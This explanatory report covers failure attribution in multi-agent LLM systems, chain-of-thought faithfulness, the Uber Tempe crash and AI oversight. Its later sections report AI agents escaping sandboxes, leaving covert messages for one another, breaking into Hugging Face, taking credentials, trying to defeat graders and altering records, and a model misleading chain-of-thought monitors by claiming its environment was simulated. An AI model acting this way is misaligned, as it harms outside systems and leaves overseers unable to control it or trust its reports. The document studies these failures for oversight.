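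MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarizes the groups as problems of system design, such as ignoring the task's requirements or having no rule for when to stop; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input; and missing or incorrect verification. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), these made up about 42%, 37% and 21% of failures respectively in an analysis of more than 200 traces. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives a larger count of 1,642 traces, which a language model labelled. The forecast that passed the museum's checker would count as a verification failure. That label helps an engineer choose a remedy but not find where the forecast came from.

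The types of failure also depend on how a system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep their own private context. These agents cannot lose a shared conversation history, which is one of MAST's failure types, but they have new problems, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability they need.

Many of TRAIL's 841 errors are small, and formatting mistakes and ignored instructions account for 42% of them. Failures in the surrounding software, such as a rejected password or an overloaded service, were rare but hard to recover from. The mix is partly artificial, because the researchers gave their programming agent extra restrictions, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors.

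### How accurately models name the agent and the step

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find which agent made the mistake in a log, and at which step. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for naming the step, with an average accuracy of 14.2%. On the Captain-Agent runs, which have at most ten steps, reading the whole log at once found the right step less often than random guessing, which would be right 19% of the time.

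The errors partly averaged out over many runs. For Magentic-One, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as most often responsible for failures. A method that is usually wrong about the exact step of an individual failure may therefore still help a team decide which agent to improve.

TRAIL was also hard for the models of early 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its joint score for finding errors and classifying them correctly was only 18.3% on web-research traces and 5.0% on programming traces. Length was one reason, since the programming traces averaged over 600,000 tokens and three of the eight models could not process them in full.

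Methods published in 2026 do considerably better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which traces the wrong answer back through the steps that supplied its information and looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without progress. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a special-purpose model to name faulty agents and steps.

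| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMFA | Who&When, Magentic-One runs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| EMFA | Who&When, Captain-Agent runs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| DCFA, with its best model | Who&When, Magentic-One runs | Not reported | 24.1% |
| DCFA, with its best model | Who&When, Captain-Agent runs | Not reported | 53.2% |
| Chen and colleagues' replay method | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
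| ASCon | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |

These rows can't be ranked against each other because the test conditions differed. DCFA and the replay method received the correct answer to the agents' task, while EMFA did not. TraceElephant's labels mark the point of no return, so a model that named step 2 in the museum case would be right on Who&When and wrong on TraceElephant. ASCon's higher scores come from a different collection, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right step in 32.7% of cases without special training.

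Small samples also exaggerate the differences. On the 58 Magentic-One runs, EMFA beats the next-best method, the causal-graph method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, by 3.4 percentage points, or two runs. EMFA also did better with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, than with three newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, possibly because EMFA's instructions contain rules for dividing blame, for example between the agent that wrote a plan and the one that carried it out. A model may learn the labellers' conventions from such rules, as well as the causes of failure.

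### What fuller traces add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer could not reliably find the responsible step from the log. For TraceElephant, they placed a small program between the agents and the language model to copy every request and response. Each step therefore includes the agent's instructions, the messages it could see, and the input and output of any tool it used. The trace also comes with a description of the whole system and its code.

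With the full trace, a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With outputs alone, its accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 19%, and removing only the system description lowered it to 23%.

The museum case shows why an engineer needs to see the checker's inputs as well as its outputs. The outputs show that the checker approved the figures, but not whether its instructions mentioned sources or whether it received the search results. If the orchestrator had passed on only the number 10%, the checker could not have verified it against the search results, and the orchestrator would be the component to fix.

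Some errors are hard to find even with a full trace. In the Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 52% for failures in the last third of the run but only 8% for those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad early plan may have no visible effect until much later, whereas a late failure tends to leave a clear contradiction nearby.

### How DCFA chooses a step

One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a 15-step Magentic-One run about Unlambda, an unusual programming language. The agents had to say which character was missing from a program. The correct answer was a backtick, but they answered "k". DCFA looks for the decisive error in six stages:

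1. A language model reads the trace and lists every step that looks wrong, with a reason. Here, the web-browsing agent had returned incomplete definitions at step 8, and the orchestrator had passed them on unchecked at step 9.
2. The model draws a graph of how steps depend on one another. It adds an arrow from an earlier step to a later one only if it judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about.
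3. Using the graph, the model proposes a first suspect, step 9.
4. DCFA writes a corrected version of the whole trace. For each step i, it combines the corrected steps up to i with the original steps after i, and a model predicts the final answer.
5. DCFA moves along the arrows from the first suspect, both forwards and backwards. It always goes to the neighbour whose correction most improves the predicted answer, and it stops when no neighbour improves it.
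6. A model chooses the decisive error from the steps collected on the way.

In stage 5, the improvement from correcting step i is

ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

where S(i) measures how similar in meaning the predicted answer is to the correct one after corrections up to step i. If S rises from 0.4 to 0.9 when step 12 joins the corrected steps, for instance, then ΔS(12) is 0.5.

DCFA chose step 12, where an assistant agent had invented a solution from the incomplete definitions. Wang and colleagues explain that correcting step 8 or 9 would have reduced the problem, but correcting step 12 helped most.

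However, the score may favour late steps. When DCFA corrects step 8, it leaves the original text of step 12 in place, including the invented solution. In a real run, the assistant would have received complete definitions and might have written something else. The prediction depends on whether the model follows the old text or accounts for how the assistant would have responded to the correction. In the museum case, a trace with the right figure at step 2 and "10%" at steps 3 to 6 is inconsistent, so a model could reasonably predict either answer.

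Stages 4 to 6 also increase the average time per failure from 32 seconds to 300, while average accuracy rises only from 30.1% to 32.7%.

### Reasoning about a correction or making it

DCFA does not rerun the agents. EMFA also asks a model whether a minimal repair of a suspected step would prevent the failure, and Liao and colleagues state that they do not replay the system. They point out that this matches how people labelled Who&When. The labels record the correction that experts believed would have worked, so a method could agree with every label without anyone having repaired a run.

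Chen and colleagues' replay method comes closer to an experiment. It selects up to three suspected steps and records what each should have produced. It then replays the run up to the suspected step, changes the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and checks whether the next three steps improve. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or by about seven runs out of 220. The researchers stop after three steps because many of the systems have design problems that make the task fail later anyway, and because random variation grows with every step. An improvement therefore shows that the correction helped in the next few steps, but not that the task would have succeeded.

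CausalFlow, a repair method described earlier, does continue to the end. Some projects also use replay to produce the labels. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), AgenTracer's developers trained its attribution model on runs they had labelled by replaying failures with corrections and by planting faults.

A single successful rerun is weak evidence, because the agents might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. An engineer should also repeat the later steps with the original mistake in place. If the museum team succeeds in 9 of 10 reruns with the right figure and in 1 of 10 with the forecast, the forecast made a large difference. If it succeeds in 6 and 5 instead, the forecast explains little of the failure. Reruns can also affect the outside world, such as by sending an email twice, so engineers need a copy of the environment in which the agents can act safely.

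### Chain of thought as evidence

Many traces include some of the agents' chain of thought. Suppose the search agent had written, "I can't find the 2024 total, so I'll use the forecast." An engineer would know immediately what to test. If the checker had written, "I compared both figures with their sources", she could check the tool log to see whether it had opened those sources.

Such comparisons find faults. In one TRAIL trace, an agent wrote that it would call a search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task on the screen. The labellers rated this a high-impact error. An engineer reading only the chain of thought would have believed the search took place.

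The chain of thought may also omit what determined an answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested this by adding biases to multiple-choice prompts, such as a suggested wrong answer or worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, yet the models' explanations almost never mentioned the bias and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

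Models trained to reason at length before answering mention such influences more often, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An engineer should therefore not conclude that a misleading web page had no effect just because the agent's reasoning does not mention it.

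Engineers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish. The answer changed often on some tasks but rarely on others. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably didn't need the written reasoning to reach it.

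Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that chain of thought can still be good evidence when the model needs the reasoning to compute its answer, rather than to justify the answer afterwards. A language model can do only a limited amount of work before it produces each token. For a long enough calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a mistake in the calculation is likely to appear in the text. When the researchers made tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, models had trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor unless they received substantial help.

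The argument applies to some faults better than others. If the museum's analyst had to combine monthly figures from twelve departments, its written working would probably show where the sum went wrong. The search agent's choice of a forecast over an official total takes little computation, so the reason for it may never appear in writing. As models learn to do more without writing, fewer tasks will require them to show their working. The text a task does require may also be too terse for a person to follow.

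Developers have reported cases in which a 2026 model's answer contradicted its reasoning. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept calculating 24 in its reasoning but answering 48. The reasoning text was still useful, because it showed that the calculation had succeeded and that the fault lay between the reasoning and the answer. When the same model misreported a tool's result, the tool's log would have exposed the mistake.

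Sometimes the reasoning is missing altogether. After the Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning, an engineer with only the later requests could not have read why the model made its earlier edits. Chen and colleagues argue that visible reasoning matters less for failure attribution than a record of what each agent received. A complete record of inputs would have helped engineers find the Claude Code bug, because every request after the deletion began lacked the old reasoning.

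## Operators and organisations as parts of the failure

An agent system's trace records what the software did but usually leaves out the people who watched the system, chose its safeguards or decided how closely to supervise it. Their decisions can also contribute to a failure. Investigators examined both the software and the people after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

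*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs a crash in which a vehicle driven by Uber's software hit a pedestrian. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

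### What the software detected

The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software assigned each object to a class, such as vehicle or bicycle, then used the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class to predict where it would go next. A vehicle, for example, would probably stay in its lane.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
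|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

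Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions. So it treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects that stood still or moved along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, there was no room left to do so.

The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, and a single correct label might not have been enough for it to predict her crossing. Uber had not included crossing the road among the possible goals for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

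### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard. The company was worried about false alarms, and the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The car did not alert her when the delay began.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Hard braking no longer could, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, then hit the woman at 39 mph.

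A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how Uber's braking settings interacted. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to increase by only 5 m/s² each second. If Uber had removed the delay and let the car brake to soften a crash as well as prevent one, the car, travelling at 43 mph about 22 metres from the point of impact, would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. If braking had also been able to increase by 20 m/s² each second, the limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. An engineer who tested only the first set of changes would have underestimated how much the delay mattered.

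The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking system. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. This is a feature interaction, like the one between call forwarding and call waiting. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule so both systems could operate together.

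Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may be too optimistic. But in a test-track reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard Volvo also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

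### The operator and her employer

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor an automated system too little, usually because it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Improving the software can therefore make its human backup less reliable, much as a better disparity model made some car detectors worse.

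About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car to record unusual events. A new tablet made recording simpler, so Uber gave that job to the operator as well. The NTSB concluded that this increased the operator's workload and removed someone who might have noticed a hazard or reminded her to watch the road.

Uber also had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, so it had reason to think the problem went beyond one person. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

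### What an explanation of the classifier would have shown

If an engineer had run a feature attribution on the lidar data from 2.6 seconds before impact, it might have highlighted the bicycle's wheels and frame. That would help explain why the software classified the object as a "bicycle" rather than a "pedestrian". The engineer could then have added examples of people pushing bicycles to the training data.

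That repair might have prevented this crash, but it would have left the other faults in place. If the software had kept reclassifying another unusual object, such as a person pushing a shopping trolley, it would again have discarded the object's earlier positions. No one could have learned anything from the attribution about the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system or the operator's phone.

Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. But it differed from the old version in several ways, so the simulation does not show which change prevented the crash. To find out, an engineer could feed the old version's changing classifications into the new path predictor. If the predictor still predicted the crossing, keeping the earlier positions and allowing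 for crossings away from a crosswalk would have been enough, even with a poor classifier.

### The objection to root causes

An attentive operator, the Volvo system and the new software would each probably have prevented the death. If so, the absence of each one is a necessary explanation by itself, with a degree of responsibility of 1. The formal definitions provide no way to choose one of the three as the cause.

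The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving software. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Yet none of its six recommendations was about the operator. It addressed two to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle officials and one to Uber.

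Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that looking for a root cause is a mistake. On his account, complex systems always contain flaws, but their defences usually stop any one flaw from causing a disaster. Several flaws have to combine, so each is necessary but none is sufficient. Cook thought that naming one of them as the root cause did more to satisfy a need for blame than to explain the accident.

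The Tempe crash fits this description well. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and that stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries in the previous ten years. The crash required a person in the road, software that kept changing how it classified her, a system that delayed braking, and an operator who was looking away.

Engineers still have to decide what to repair, but they can do so without claiming to have found the only cause. They can ask which change would prevent the most other failures, and at what cost. Dismissing the operator would have left her replacement with the same monotonous job and little supervision, whereas keeping the Volvo system on would help any operator. Cook's objection is also weaker when one fault reliably reproduces a failure by itself, as a missing temperature conversion can.

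### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed *STAMP* (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem instead of reducing accidents to a chain of broken parts. A controller can be a program, a person or a public authority. It acts on a process and needs feedback to keep its model of that process accurate. An accident can therefore happen even when every component works as intended. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and its braking software worked as designed.

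| Controller | What it was supposed to control | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The car | A continuous record of the woman's movement |
| Operator | The car, as a backup | Attention to the road, and an alert when the braking delay began |
| Uber's supervisors | The operators | Regular checks of the video |
| Arizona | Companies testing on its roads | A process for reviewing their safety plans |

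STAMP's hazard method, *STPA* (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), applies the same idea before an accident. Analysts first list the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the controllers and the feedback between them, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could happen. An action can be unsafe in four ways, which for emergency braking might look like this:

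- **The controller does not act.** The car does not brake hard because a collision is already unavoidable.
- **The controller acts when it should not.** The car brakes hard for an object that isn't there, and another car runs into it from behind.
- **The controller acts at the wrong time.** The car waits one second before braking.
- **The controller stops too soon or continues too long.** The car releases the brakes because the class of the object ahead has changed.

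Uber's delay reduced the second danger but created the third. The company had some reason to worry, since in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. But the NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms.

STPA suits learned components because analysts can ask what would happen if a classifier kept changing its answer before they know why it might. A model explanation becomes useful in the last step, when analysts look for conditions that could cause the unstable answers. But STPA lists dangerous scenarios without calculating how likely each one is, so it does not show which repair would prevent the most accidents.

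### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Unlike the car in Tempe, which requested help too late, a driverless car in a later case in Austin, Texas, requested help in time but received the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, the car, operated by the robotaxi company Waymo, stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the NTSB's preliminary findings. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

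If the human assistant had answered "Yes", the car would presumably have kept waiting. But that does not show why the assistant was wrong. The video may have been poor, the question unclear, or the assistant in a hurry. Investigators would also want to know whether the car's own sensors had detected the stop arms and, if so, why the assistant's answer overrode them. An explanation of the vision model could answer only part of that.

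*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January the Austin school district had recorded 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and Atlanta schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Waymo told regulators that it had finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after 17 November. The count also depends on how many cars were driving near school buses and how carefully schools checked their video, so it does not prove the fix was useless. Waymo told CBS News that its performance had improved materially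 since the update (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

If a remote assistant's mistake caused some of the later incidents, the fix may have repaired the fault it targeted even though the cars kept passing buses. Engineers would need to sort the incidents by cause before judging the fix.

### Clinicians who saw a biased model's explanations

The Tempe operator wasn't looking, and the NTSB's preliminary findings do not establish what the Waymo assistant could see. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when people do look at a model's output and also receive an explanation of it. The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

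The participants read nine descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI, to establish their normal accuracy, and six came with predictions from either a standard model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital clinicians, 226 participants were randomly assigned to see the predictions with explanations, in the form of images showing what the model had relied on, and 231 to see only the predictions.

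Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above normal with the standard model and explanations, and 11.3 points below normal with the biased model and no explanations. Adding explanations to the biased model reduced the loss by about 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this could have concluded that the model was using signs of age to diagnose a lung or heart problem. But most of the harm from the biased predictions remained even with the explanations.

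Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why do explanations fail?* that an explanation succeeds only if the model is accurate, the explanation is faithful and meets the user's needs, and the user understands it and uses it properly. Here the model was wrong, and the explanation seems to have reflected that, but the clinicians either did not understand what it implied or did not act on it. A more faithful heat map would not have fixed that, although a plain warning that the model had used bone density might have helped.

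The task may also have been unreasonable. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, describes the overseer's job as identifying bad behaviour rather than diagnosing it. A clinician in that role only has to reject wrong predictions. The heat maps required clinicians to work out what the model had learned and whether it was medically relevant, which is closer to an engineer's job.

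The experiment was a survey in which clinicians read written cases, with no real patients and no consequences, and the explanations were all images. In practice, clinicians might be more careful, or busier and more trusting of the model. The researchers also chose how biased the model was, so the 11.3-point loss is not an estimate of the harm that hospital AI usually does.

### Catching errors or accepting advice

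Later studies often measure whether explanations improve overall accuracy, which can rise even when people catch fewer errors. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and clinicians who reject a wrong answer always find the right one. Without explanations, they accept 68 of the 80 correct answers and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so they are right 80 times. With explanations, they trust the model more, accepting 76 correct answers but rejecting only 8 wrong ones, so they are right 84 times. They also show more *overreliance*, the tendency to accept a system's output when it is wrong, because they now accept 12 wrong answers instead of 8.

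*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that clinicians made better decisions when given explanations, but the study used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Its results therefore can't show whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice. The paper acknowledges this limit and recommends testing different types of error.

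Comparing people's performance with and without explanations can also show that most of the benefit comes from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with its predictions. Adding SmoothGrad heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but that increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons completed the three conditions in sequence, so practice may account for some of the gains.

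The same review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight randomly assigned 118 people to three types of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer, did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust is an improvement only when the model is trustworthy.

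### Who receives the explanations

Inside organisations, explanations are usually for engineers rather than clinicians. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. They found that most explanations in use helped machine-learning engineers debug their models, rather than serving the people affected by the models' decisions.

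More recent published cases fit that pattern. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI used explanations of models' internals to investigate unwanted behaviour before or during development. The companies chose to publish this work, so the cases don't show how common the practice is elsewhere. Similarly, the medical experiments show what clinicians do with explanations in a study, not in routine hospital work.

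Engineers can retrain a model or change its code, so it makes sense to give them explanations of it. But they may have no authority over staffing, supervision or the choice of safeguards, and the people who do may never see the engineers' findings. Uber regularly reviewed video from its driving system's cameras to develop the software, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video of the operators who were supposed to step in when the software failed.

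## What explanations contribute to oversight and monitoring

A common argument for explainable AI is that anyone who oversees a system, and not only its engineers, needs explanations of its models. The argument has three premises:

1. Overseers must be able to correct a system's failures.
2. Correcting a failure requires knowing its cause.
3. A model explanation reveals the cause.

If all three are true, nobody can properly oversee a system without an explanation of its models.

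The first premise is reasonable, but "correct" can mean either stopping the harm or removing the fault. If the hospital's sepsis alert misses patients, the staff can stop the harm by examining everyone themselves instead of relying on the alert, or they can remove the fault by adding the missing temperature conversion.

Stopping the harm often doesn't require knowing the cause, so the second premise is too strong. Anthropic's engineers, for example, undid a change on Sonnet 4 without reproducing the problem there. But this approach only works if someone can guess which change to undo and there is an earlier version that worked. If a model acquired its fault gradually over months of training, there may be no such version.

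The third premise fails whenever the cause is outside the model, as with Uber's braking delay or Claude's misrouted requests. A model explanation can also help little when the model is at fault, as when the clinicians saw a biased model's heat maps.

### Stopping agents before knowing what they had done

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tests the second premise in more detail. The company was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they used an internal server that supplied software packages to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traces most of this activity to an unreleased research model and the rest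 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were scanning the internal network and using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4 to 6 July | The package server went down, and agents had taken administrator control of it | They rebuilt the server and blocked the weakness the agents had used |
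| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | They stopped the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | The agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials |

On 19 July, the staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert, before they knew of any connection with Hugging Face. They could intervene without first explaining the failure. On 27 June, responders had already traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but the test continued. Knowing the source of a problem is therefore not enough to make people intervene if they don't consider the problem serious.

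The 6 July repair gives the second premise some support. OpenAI had correctly identified and fixed a weakness in the server. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness. The repair had blocked one route to the internet without changing whatever made the agents look for one. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

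The third premise is less well supported, because the agents' reasoning could show why they wanted internet access, but not why many of them shared a password or why the June alert did not stop the test.

An organisation usually needs a failure explanation to prevent a failure from recurring, and a model explanation can supply part of it when the model is partly at fault. This is a reason to keep good records and employ people who can investigate them, but it does not show that everyone who supervises a system must understand its models.

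Engineers can sometimes fix a problem without knowing its cause. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product, and the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its previous level in some cases. But an engineer who doesn't know why the models attacked infrastructure can't easily predict whether the same fix will work in a different kind of task.

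### What different overseers need

The argument treats oversight as one job, but the people who do it make different decisions.

| Role | Decision | What the person or program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Whether to raise an alarm | A signal that distinguishes harmful activity from normal activity |
| Operator | Whether to stop the system, undo a change or take over | Authority, a reliable way to intervene, and some idea of what stopping would disrupt |
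| Engineer | What to repair | A cause that someone can change, and a way to test the repair |
| Outside investigator | What happened, and whether the company's account is right | Complete records, access to staff and models, and freedom to publish |

A monitor can detect a problem without explaining it. The alert of 19 July identified unusual account activity but gave no information about why an agent was responsible. Explanations can improve monitoring if they reveal a plan before anyone carries it out. OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of chains of thought, and estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew the details of this incident when it made the estimate, so the estimate doesn't show how well the system would detect an unfamiliar incident or how many false alarms it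 would raise.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a separate set of incidents, Anthropic had told Claude models that they were in simulated hacking exercises without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic later tested monitors on the records, those that read the chain of thought treated this claim as true and missed the incident, though they caught the others. Monitors built to block harmful actions in real time were more reliable. A monitor should therefore check what an agent is doing even when the agent's explanation sounds harmless.

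Operators need a rule for what to do when they don't know the cause of an alert. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity after a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule might have ended the test on 27 June. However, if most alerts turn out to be false, the responders may become as tired of them as the hospital's nurses were.

Engineers need more than this because they have to choose what to change. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This suggests that agents looked for other options because their tasks were unsolvable.

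But agents with larger reasoning budgets also used the board more, and an agent with a hard task has more reason to keep going. An engineer could separate the two influences by giving the same agents the same budget but only solvable tasks. If they still looked for ways out, removing the unsolvable tasks would not be enough to stop them.

### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on site over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files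 from the main message board.

With these records, the investigators could reconstruct the order of events and report the agents' stated reasons for taking part. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Most had an ExploitGym task, and those that started looking for a way to cheat usually had an impossible one. Their instructions allowed them to exploit a program only through one specified weakness, which could not work for some programs.

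The investigators also found a motive for the attack on Hugging Face that an engineer might not have guessed. According to METR, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on the check they were trying to defeat.

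OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Different agents may have had different reasons, but the two accounts imply different fixes. Hiding the solutions more carefully would do little about agents that already had them. Removing the impossible tasks could help under either account.

The choice of transcripts limited what the investigators could learn. OpenAI first gave them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample could not show how many agents read about the attack and did not take part. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from agents that had used the message board. These showed that more than 90% of the 533 agents on the board when the attack grew took part.

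To check the new set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But tens of thousands of agents had been running, and the investigators had almost no transcripts from those that never found the board. They could therefore better explain what agents did after finding the board than why only some agents found it.

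METR does not know why many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. It found that the agents had altered some of the records, whereas OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to alter records affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

### Why the training remained unexplained

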